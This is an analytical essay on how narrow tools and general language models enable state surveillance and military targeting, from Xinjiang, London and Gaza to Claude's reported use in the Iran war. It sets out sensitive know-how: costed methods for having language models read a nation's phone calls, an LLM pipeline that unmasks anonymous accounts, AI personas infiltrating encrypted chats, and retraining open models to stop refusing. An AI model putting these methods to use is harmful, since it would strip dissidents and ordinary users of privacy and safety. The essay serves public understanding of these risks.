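Much of the platform seems to have been ordinary rule-based software. Human Rights Watch describes conditional statements such as "if the driver is not the car's owner, investigate the driver". The bulletin also describes a crude score, in which several tags on one person raised the hazard level and led to harsher treatment. A clerk could apply such rules by hand to one family, but not to a whole region every day. Human Rights Watch could not establish how much the central system also used machine learning to choose people. Machine learning's clearest role was in face recognition and plate reading, which turned video into names and places that the rules could use.

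The Chinese government presents the campaign as a defence against separatism, terrorism and extremism, after attacks such as the bombing of an Urumqi market in 2014. It said in a March 2019 white paper that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. ICIJ reported that officials called the detainees "students" who would "graduate". China's embassy in London dismissed the leaked documents as a fabrication, but James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, judged them "very authentic". Counter-terrorism could explain some of the searches, but Human Rights Watch found that many, perhaps most, of the behaviours the platform looked for had no clear connection to terrorism. One of these behaviours, owning WhatsApp, was not a crime in China.

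Narrow tools were enough for this harm under the four tests. Reading plates and comparing records are fixed tasks, party officials did the planning, and nobody had a capable general-purpose model in 2017. The harm was severe because a very large number of people were detained with no release date.

### Does police face recognition reduce protest?

The software's effect in Xinjiang is impossible to isolate because the government introduced cameras, checkpoints, home visits and camps together. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) instead compared 344 prefectures across China. They searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 that police and other security bodies had signed with face recognition companies. They measured unrest with a database of news reports that recorded 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.

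Police bought more face recognition software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, face recognition contracts rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes it hard to measure what the purchases achieved, because the places with the most protests could also have the most software, and a simple comparison could make it look as if face recognition causes unrest.

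Beraja and colleagues got around this with the weather. Rain and thunder affect whether people protest, and no police force controls them. The economists used local weather, together with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, to predict unrest in each prefecture. They then tested whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect where police already owned more face recognition. In standard deviations, their main estimate is

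effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × police AI stock,

where a stock of 0 is the average and a stock of 1 is one standard deviation above it. The effect therefore falls from 0.92 to 0.69, or by a quarter, when a prefecture goes from an average stock to a high one. A similar increase in software and high-resolution cameras together cut the effect by at least half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest.

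This is good evidence, though weaker than an experiment. Police forces chose how much software to buy, so those that bought more may have differed in other ways. The economists found that AI bought by civilian bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that well-run local governments explain the result. Past unrest made no clear difference either, and accounting for police hiring barely changed the estimate. However, the main estimate is imprecise. It is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, though it meets the stricter 5 per cent level with a control for population.

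The results also do not show how the software has its effect. Police may have caught organisers before a protest, or people may have stayed at home because they expected a camera to recognise them.

### Deployments in late 2026

Hong Kong's police switched on face recognition in their SmartView street camera network on 16 November 2026. The network has over 10,000 cameras, with 60,000 planned by 2028, according to *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The news agency AFP puts the number at more than 5,000 in Noovo Info's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026). Police want to use face recognition to find suspects and missing people, and they also cite national security. Officers need a supervisor's approval before each use, and the force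 promises to keep face recognition data for no more than 180 days.

Hong Kong's police chief says the cameras had already helped solve more than 1,000 cases, but he will not publish technical details, according to Sing Tao Daily's (星島日報) *警務處處長周一鳴：銳眼計劃下周一啟動人面識別功能* (2026). The cameras have used face recognition for only three weeks, which is too short to show much harm or benefit. The main fear is political, because the city's courts have already jailed dozens of opposition figures under the national security law.

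London's police have published much more about their results. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, over a quarter of them for involvement in violence against women and girls. Total arrests since the force began using the cameras had passed 1,400, and more than 1,000 of those people had been charged or cautioned. After winning a court challenge to its use of the cameras, the force put the total at over 2,100. In 2025 it scanned more than 3.5 million faces and made 1,010 arrests, or about one for every 3,500 faces, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. Some of these people were wanted for rape or kidnap, so the benefit is real, although police would have found some of them without the cameras.

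A trial of fixed facial recognition cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports one false alert among 470,000 people scanned. Overall crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent from the year before, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), but without a comparison with similar areas that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of this the cameras caused. The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans in England and Wales. So far the known harms are mistaken identifications and the loss of privacy for millions of passers-by, which are well short of severe harm.

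British immigration officers are extending facial recognition to people not suspected of a crime. A Home Office policy of 8 October 2026 covers administrative immigration cases, but officers may not act on an alert alone, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). The main use is to find people who try to return after deportation, as the Home Office's *Immigration Enforcement* explains. A trial has taken place at the ferry port of Holyhead, and IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reports that ministers are considering using it at transport hubs and public events. The3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, fears that errors in immigration records will lead officers to stop the wrong people.

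In the United States, number-plate readers and immigration databases are already used together. Epstein (2026) describes this in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, written for the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group that campaigns against these uses. Federal agencies often benefit from the plate data that local police collect with cameras made by the company Flock. Immigration officers also have an app from the data company Palantir that maps possible deportation targets and scores how likely each address is to be current. Epstein fears that the government will use the same databases against citizens who oppose it, which would be much closer to severe harm. The article has more evidence for the monitoring of migrants, visa holders and protesters than for a general loss of political freedom.

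Three American officers have also faced charges over alleged misuse of license plate readers, according to Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026). At least ten local governments have moved to restrict or drop Flock cameras, whereas people in Xinjiang had no council that could vote to shut down the platform used there.

India's home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament in March 2020 that police had used face recognition to identify more than 1,100 people after deadly riots in Delhi. Police suspected those people of past crimes. With a different watchlist, police could use the same software to arrest known activists before a protest, which would be a more direct attack on political liberty.

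### Would the same harm have happened without AI?

Police made the arrests in Xinjiang, and guards ran the camps. Governments detained and deported people en masse long before AI. In May 1944, Soviet secret police deported more than 180,000 Crimean Tatars in about three days. Under Mao Zedong, Chinese police could detain anyone who left their registered home area. The software used in Xinjiang therefore matters only if it changed how many people were detained, how much detaining them cost, or who was selected.

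The way people were selected probably changed most. The Soviet police took a whole nationality, while the platform helped officials to intern some people, confine others to their home districts and let the rest travel to work. Human Rights Watch argues that this allowed the authorities to bring back Mao-era control while keeping the free movement of labour that a modern economy needs. But the finer selection was no fairer, as the case of the man with WhatsApp on his phone shows.

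The scale of monitoring also grew. A Mao-era work unit could keep a file on every employee but could not check every petrol purchase against a list of car owners. The number of people detained can't be attributed to the tools in the same way, since the Soviet example shows that a state can detain a population quickly without such tools if it doesn't care whom it takes.

The evidence is mixed on whether automated surveillance reduces the need for staff. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying face recognition, and that a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. Epstein goes further, arguing that automation frees the US government from the limits of its staff numbers. Experience in Xinjiang suggests otherwise, because a computer can flag someone at almost no cost, but an officer still has to visit them. The authorities there had sent 200,000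 officials to visit and watch residents since 2014, and one official complained that colleagues' eyes were red from the work the platform gave them.

Databases and simple rules seem to have mattered more to the detentions in Xinjiang than machine learning did, although nobody outside the central system can be sure. If every face recognition program there had stopped working in 2017, officers would still have had identity cards, phone records and lists of relatives. The detentions would probably have gone ahead, with more gaps in the tracking.

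### Could surveillance make a government permanent?

Some people fear that these tools could keep an authoritarian government in power permanently. *AI-tocracy* describes one way this could happen. Unrest leads police to buy face recognition, the sales help companies develop more software, and better software helps prevent unrest. Companies that won a police contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 per cent, and some of these were for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues think this cycle could entrench a regime, but they say this is not inevitable and that China's stability does not yet depend mainly on AI.

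The tools could also help a ruler control officials. The Xinjiang app recorded officers' locations when they filed information and scored how well they did their tasks. Control over officials matters because a government can fall when its police or army stop obeying orders, even if the public does not protest.

Surveillance could lower a government's risk of losing power without making its rule permanent. A government with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year has a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century (0.98¹⁰⁰). If surveillance cut the yearly risk by a quarter, to 1.5 per cent, that chance would rise to 22 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance, the yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent, a twentieth of the original. These risks are invented, and *AI-tocracy* measured protests rather than changes of government, but even a large effect on protest would not by itself be enough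 for permanent rule.

Governments also fall through coups, lost wars, economic collapse and quarrels over who rules next. Cameras do little to prevent most of these, and East Germany's Stasi did not save its government in 1989. Fear can make surveillance less informative too. Many former Xinjiang residents told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance to family or neighbours, so listening to their calls would reveal little about what they thought.

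The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, for most of that time without any of these tools, so its survival since buying them is weak evidence that they work. A better test would compare, over decades, many authoritarian governments that bought the tools with similar ones that did not. It would need to check whether any advantage lasts once opponents learn to leave their phones at home, and to record how governments fell. If uprisings became rare but coups stayed as common as before, surveillance would be protecting rulers from the public but not from their own generals.

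## What does a general model add to surveillance?

The narrow tools described so far can collect and sort records, but for the most part people still have to work out what the records mean. For decades, this need for human interpretation limited how much a government could learn about its population, however many records it collected.

### The shortage of readers

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, dealt with the problem by hiring. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees and roughly 189,000 informers in a country of just over 16 million people, or about one employee for every 180 residents. At the same ratio, the UK today would have about 380,000 secret police. If all of them did nothing but listen to phone calls, they would hear about a quarter of the calls people in Britain make.

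The US National Security Agency (NSA) relied on computers instead, and collected more data than it could use. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the scale of the collection in 2013. James Ball, a journalist who worked on the Guardian's reporting of the leak, writes in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that the NSA's director wanted to "collect it all", but the agency could not analyse that much data in real time. When Congress asked for results, the NSA could point only to an $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab.

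The donation is weaker evidence of a labour shortage than it seems. The programme recorded who had phoned whom but not what they said, so extra staff would have had no conversations to read. It may also have caught few terrorists because there were few to catch.

### Surveillance and spying

The security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go, whom they meet and what they buy, from spying, which records what they say, for example with a hidden microphone. Schneier (2023) argues in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* that phones, payment cards and apps made surveillance cheap enough to apply to everybody, while spying still needed a person to make sense of each conversation. Censors could block posts containing certain words, but that method was crude and easy to get around.

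Mass surveillance can sometimes find people nobody suspected. One of Schneier's examples is a search for pairs of phones that move towards each other, switch off, and come back on an hour later while moving apart, which could indicate a secret meeting. Narrow software can run that search, but an analyst must first think of the pattern and express it in times and places. No rule about times and places can find everyone who is talking a colleague into going on strike.

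A language model can search calls directly for talk of a strike. It can summarise an hour-long call and judge whether "I could kill him" is a threat or an expression of annoyance. It can connect a remark about a new job in one call with a hospital appointment mentioned in another. An official can then ask in plain language who in a town has been discussing a strike and who suggested it first. The model will miss some things and misread others, as human listeners do.

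Intelligence agencies already use AI for some of this work. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* recounts that in 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 said their agencies used it to summarise material and pick out important information. The campaign group thinks agencies probably also use AI to analyse sentiment and map relationships. It had to infer this from leaks, procurement requests and public statements, so outsiders know little about how well these systems work.

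### Putting names to anonymous accounts

The best public measurements of what language models add to surveillance come from *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), a study of anonymous online accounts. The researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each person's posts, then gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt took minutes and cost $1 to $4, while a human investigator might need hours.

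These people were easier to find than most, because they had never tried to hide. A harder test used partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and named 11. The researchers judged nine of those answers correct, although they could not fully confirm them.

For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues replaced the agent with a fixed series of steps. A language model summarises what each account reveals about its owner. A second program turns the summaries into lists of numbers and finds the closest candidates, as a face search does. A language model then picks the most likely candidate, and the system answers only if its confidence is high enough. In the first large test, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the one belonging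 to each person.

They compared this with an older method, first used to match anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles. It works like the record linkage described earlier. In the LinkedIn test, it compared 332 details, such as cities, employers and programming languages. In the table, precision is the share of a method's answers that are right, and recall is the share of people it correctly matches.

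| Task | Precision | Recall, older method | Recall, language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 90% | 0.1% | 54.2% |
| The same | 99% | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Match people's comments in different Reddit film forums | 99% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match people's Reddit comments from before and after a one-year gap | 99% | Close to 0% | About 33% |

On the film forums, where the system scored low, its success depended heavily on what users had written. At 90 per cent precision, it matched 3 per cent of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

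In all of these tests, the right account was among the candidates. A real search would include many people who have no account there, so a larger share of its answers would be wrong. At the 90 per cent setting, the LinkedIn test produced about 54 right answers and six wrong ones for every 100 people. If only one person in ten had an account, and the search still gave six wrong answers per 100 people, a search for 1,000 people would produce about 54 right answers and 60 wrong ones. At the 99 per cent setting, the same search would produce about 45 right answers and five wrong ones.

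A larger pool of candidates also makes the task harder. At 90 per cent precision, recall fell from 68 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55 per cent with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues estimate that it would be about 27 per cent with 100 million, but they did not test a pool that large.

Even so, the gap between the two methods is very large, and most of it comes from the language model's judgement. On its own, the search for similar summaries found only 4.4 per cent of people at 99 per cent precision. A skilled investigator could have spotted the same clues, but nobody could afford to assign one to every account.

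### What it would cost to read every call

Transcribing all of the UK's phone calls would cost about $5.5 million a year in computing, but a person or a machine would then have to read the transcripts. At 150 words a minute, 2.73 billion hours of calls contain about 24.6 trillion words. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three English words make about four tokens, so the transcripts would come to about 32.8 trillion tokens.

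Several companies sold small models in 2025 at about 10 cents per million tokens read. At that price, the cost of reading a year of calls is

32.8 trillion × $0.10 ÷ 1 million ≈ $3.3 million.

Text that a model writes typically costs about four times as much per token as text it reads. If the average call lasts four minutes, a 50-word note on each of the 41 billion calls would add $1.1 million. The 2025 price is probably too high by now, since models had become 100 times cheaper in three years (Carlini, 2025, *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*).

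The table compares this with a stronger model, at an assumed $5 per million tokens, and with human analysts. It assumes that an analyst reads 240 words a minute for 1,700 hours a year and costs $50,000.

| Work on a year of UK phone calls | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Transcribe them with a narrow tool | $5.5 million |
| Have a cheap model read them and write a note on each | $4.4 million |
| Have a stronger model read them | $164 million |
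| Have a million analysts read them | $50 billion |

Having a model read the calls would therefore cost about as much as transcribing them, and less than a ten-thousandth as much as paying people to read them. An agency could save more by searching for keywords first. The thousand-word search in the earlier example would return about 4.5 million passages a day. If each were 200 words long, the cheap model could read a day's passages for about $120.

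People would still have to deal with the results. On these assumptions, Britain's phone users make about 112 million calls a day, so a model that wrongly flagged one call in 10,000 would produce about 11,000 false leads daily. A stronger model could recheck them and discard many, but an officer would eventually have to decide whether to knock on a door. Carlini doubts that false alarms would restrain a government that does not care whom it harms, and the police in Xinjiang are an example.

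### When AI companies refuse

AI companies can refuse surveillance work by closing accounts. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning users who wanted help with the code and sales material for a program that looked for protests against China on Western social media. That October, it described another banned user, who wanted to propose a system to compare travel bookings with police records and warn of travel by Uyghurs. In both cases, users wanted help designing or selling a surveillance tool, rather than asking ChatGPT to do the surveillance itself. But a company can only ban accounts on its own service, and a government can run an openly published model on its own computers, where the developer never sees how it is used.

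Companies can also limit the use of their models by contract, and such limits led to a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department in 2026. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Its contracts prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept that term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

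Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence but argued that the law on domestic surveillance had not kept up with AI. US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble those scattered records into a picture of anybody's life. The ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups, later made a similar case to the court in their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026).

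The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the government also argued that control of military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The two sides may have meant different things by mass surveillance. If the term covers only what the law already forbids, Anthropic's condition would have added little to the department's existing limits. If it includes profiles built from purchased data, the condition would have ruled out a practice the department could argue was lawful. Amodei wrote that, as far as the company knew, neither restriction had hindered the military's work so far.

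On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that bars a company's products from defence work. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed:

- In California, a judge ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. A later ruling there found that the department had unlawfully punished the company for protected speech. According to EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), the court left open whether a company's limits on the use of its product are themselves protected speech.
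- In Washington, an appeals court refused in April to suspend the label, and on 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do work the department considered authorised, as Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

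The department has not waited for the outcome. In September it had begun deploying other advanced models adapted for military use, and it expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). One company's refusal therefore does little to stop a government that has other suppliers. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, argues that Congress should set the limits so that people's privacy does not depend on private contract talks.

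### Are existing models good enough?

In March 2025 Carlini thought mass surveillance would probably need models "a little bit better" than those of the time. By August 2026 Ball thought the technology was ready and governments' use of it would depend only on policy and budgets. Both could have been right, because models improved a good deal in between. Lermen and colleagues got their results with models from around the end of 2025. The cost of reading a country's calls is now trivial for a large state.

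Ball's claim still goes a little too far, because a government also needs access to what people say, and encryption prevents it from reading many conversations. Ball imagines an American crackdown in which the FBI gets around this with hundreds of AI personas. They post online for months, earn the trust of local activists and get invited into their encrypted group chats, where they can read the messages like any other member. Human undercover officers already do this, but only in a few groups at a time. No police force is known to have done it with AI on that scale, and it is uncertain how many activists would be fooled once they knew to expect it.

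Carlini also warns that software removes people who might object. Among a million human readers, some would refuse to do the work or tell a journalist about it, as Snowden did. Carlini expects that a model would never refuse, which is too pessimistic about some models. Developers can train models to turn down such work, and the Washington court accepted the department's fear that Anthropic might do something similar. But an agency with its own copy of an open model could train it to stop refusing.

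A state with enough officers can do severe harm with narrow tools that look up known people and flag everyone who breaks a fixed rule, as China did in Xinjiang. A general model adds to the harm when the government wants to know what people mean, who wrote an anonymous post, or what a private group is planning. None of this requires general agency, because officials still choose the targets and decide what happens to them. The agent in the Hacker News test planned its own web searches, but only to answer a question people had given it.

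The larger effect may be on who gets caught. Authorities in Xinjiang used crude rules and detained many people who did not oppose the government. A state that could read everyone's messages might detain fewer people and still do more damage to its opponents, because it could find the few who were starting to organise.

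## Do autonomous weapons, target lists and the tracking of nuclear forces need general AI?

Armies and secret police both collect far more pictures and intercepted messages than their staff can examine, and they use many of the same tools to search them. But an army can kill someone within minutes of a match.

The US defence department's rules define an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone activates it, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A weapon running simple software that does only one job can meet this definition. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can detect an incoming missile by radar and shoot it down on their own.

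### The steps of a drone strike

A drone without a pilot has to detect an object, classify it, follow it and fly into it. One small vision model usually detects and classifies the object. Developers train the model on labelled pictures, and it draws a box around each object in a camera frame, with a label such as "truck" and a confidence score. A tracking program matches the boxes from one frame to the next, and guidance software steers the drone towards the chosen object. The table shows how Ukrainian crews typically share the work with the software.

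| Step | What the software does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Marks possible targets in the camera picture | Sends the drone to the area |
| Classify | Labels each one, for example as a tank or a truck | Chooses which to attack |
| Follow | Keeps the chosen target in view | Can break off while the radio link lasts |
| Attack | Flies the last stretch, even after jamming cuts the link | Often nothing |

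None of these steps needs a language model or a data centre. The fullest public account is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that the models can run on cheap chips aboard drones. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the companies often start with publicly available models and retrain them on footage from the front. The software's average recognition range in combat grew from 300 metres to about a kilometre.

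### Hit rates and human control in Ukraine

According to CSIS, drones that could steer themselves to a target succeeded about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for drones that a pilot had to fly all the way. A unit that once needed eight or nine drones to hit a target could often do it with one or two. Even if success rose only from 20 to 70 per cent, a self-steering drone would be cheaper per hit as long as it cost less than three and a half times as much as an ordinary one. The CSIS study relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, who have reasons to speak well of their weapons, rather than on a controlled comparison.

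Such drones were rare at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. AI guidance reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing ones in 2026, according to Trench Art, a publication that follows the drone war. Ukrainian interceptors have also used AI guidance in dozens of strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since November 2025 (Varenikova 2026, New York Times). Some of the systems can pick out individual soldiers.

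Russia has similar technology. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that drones with machine learning could navigate without GPS and lock on to targets but still needed an operator to identify them. A developer in Ukraine's National Guard called this "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

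Unreliable target recognition is one reason to keep a human operator. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. CSIS, by contrast, concluded that the software can counter camouflage and decoys that fool the human eye. Both could be right, since a model's accuracy depends on how closely its training images resemble conditions at the front, and each side keeps changing its camouflage.

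The best-known reported attack without an operator was a test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports the account of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who says that ten drones cut their radio links, searched for targets and attacked with no human decision. Kokhanovskyy was not there, and there is no recording of the attacks. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had killed a couple of soldiers and hit a truck.

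Ukraine has not confirmed the test and officially says it does not field weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine also prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, which is hard to reconcile with the guidance now on many of its drones.

### Lavender and machine-made target lists

An army can also use software to decide whom to attack and leave the attack itself to pilots. The best-known example comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In *‘Lavender’*, published in +972 Magazine in April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham about a system of that name that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned from data on known militants and looked for people with similar traits, such as changing phones often or being in a WhatsApp group with one. At one point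 it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

As with face recognition, the number of people flagged depends on where commanders set the threshold. The officers told Abraham that a manual check of several hundred names had found about 90 per cent were correct. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Some had the same name as a militant, and others used a phone that had once belonged to one.

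Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. A large army could spare 154 analysts for six working weeks, enough time to spend an hour on each name, so the short reviews were more a choice than a result of too few staff. The officers also said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and preferred to bomb these men at home with cheap unguided bombs.

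The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. Outsiders have not been able to examine the system, so the figures depend on the officers' accounts.

If their account is right, Lavender was a narrow tool by the tests used here. Scoring people from records is a fixed task, commanders set the limits, and nothing in the account required a general-purpose model. Gaza's health ministry counted more than 67,000 deaths in the first two years of the war, which is severe harm. It is much less clear how many of those people would have lived without Lavender, because Israel had the aircraft, the bombs and other ways of choosing targets.

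### What language models add to targeting

A scoring system like Lavender can rank people but can't explain an intelligence report. When the US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the US military had software that could help with such material. Its Maven Smart System, supplied by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and included Anthropic's language model Claude. Officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Admiral Charles Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region, said AI let planners do hours or days of work in seconds (Defense One, 2026).

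US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). But armies prepare target lists long before a war, so AI did not necessarily find all of the first day's targets that day.

Accounts differ on what Claude did. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, states that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, in *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, that Claude did not draw up target lists. The disagreement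 may be partly about wording, because an officer can turn ranked points of interest into a target list very quickly.

Whichever of these accounts is right, a general model does some of the work, but people still plan it. US policy requires humans to select every target. Maven also does not assess whether hitting more targets will win a war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Nine months later, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

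### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing mostly children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and other counts exceed 170.

The basic cause appears to have been outdated targeting data. The school building had once belonged to the Iranian military base next door, but was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. In March, news organisations reported a preliminary Pentagon finding that the United States was responsible and may have used old data to choose the target. An official told The Washington Post (2026) much the same. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note never reached the people who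 needed it because the databases were not connected. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that the military had failed to take all feasible precautions.

AI's contribution is much less certain. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was more likely. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review who listed overreliance on AI, old satellite images and staff cuts among the causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises that investigation, but its headline goes well beyond the findings. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

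The Pentagon had not published its findings by then. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the government still had not directly accepted blame, although an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

The March and September accounts are compatible. People failed to correct an old record, and software may then have moved it towards a strike faster than anyone could check it. Defense One reads the case this way. Militaries have made this kind of error without modern AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA used maps that did not show its new location.

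Faster targeting makes bad records more dangerous because each checker has more targets to review. A similar mistake in 1 per cent of the 13,000 targets would have affected 130 of them. But software can also compare a recent satellite image with an old database entry, which might have caught this mistake. The US command for the region has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

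### Could drone swarms kill as many people as weapons of mass destruction?

The 2017 film *Slaughterbots* showed tiny drones that recognise people and kill them with explosives. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped make it, argues that such weapons could cause mass deaths because nobody has to supervise each one, so a few people could launch any number. Turchin and Denkenberger agree that cheap manufacture and accurate targeting could turn clouds of drones into weapons of mass destruction. But they doubt that drones alone would cause a global catastrophe, and think drones are more likely to make the world less stable. For example, drones are easier to use anonymously than nuclear missiles, so an attacker could try to frame someone else.

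A large state could produce enough drones for a mass killing. If 75 per cent of its drones each killed one person, it would need about 133,000 to kill 100,000 people, and Ukraine's factories built that many in less than four weeks in 2024. But that success rate is far too high for an attack on a city. CSIS measured attacks on military targets that an operator had usually chosen, whereas people in a city would run indoors after the first explosions, and a small charge can't do much through a solid wall.

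Range is a harder limit, because small drones mostly fly tens of kilometres at best, so somebody has to bring them close to the target. Ukraine did this in June 2025, when its agents smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and attacked air bases, but the operation took about a year and a half to prepare. An attack with 133,000 drones would be more than a thousand times as large. Larger aircraft could carry the drones instead, but ordinary air defences can shoot down those aircraft. Jamming would help defenders less than it does today, because autonomous drones would not need a radio link.

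A state that could get past these obstacles would usually have artillery and bombs that kill as many people. The larger change may be that autonomous drones reduce the number of people who have to cooperate. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days, many of them with machetes, but this took a very large number of willing participants. Autonomous drones could let a government do something similar even if most of its soldiers refused. This needs only narrow tools, though no one has yet built a force of that size. Fully coordinated swarms, in which the drones share decisions, were still small experiments when CSIS wrote, but an attacker willing to waste drones could manage without them.

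Military supporters of autonomy argue that precision saves lives because an army that hits its target with the first drone uses fewer explosives. All else being equal, this is true of any single strike. But the Australian Army Research Centre points out that drones also kill at low cost and without risk to the operator, which makes it easier to order more strikes. If precision halved civilian deaths per strike while the number of strikes tripled, total civilian deaths would rise by half. The bombing of Gaza shows another weakness in the argument because, according to the officers, a precise list of names led to unguided bombs being dropped on family homes.

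### The UN talks after November 2026

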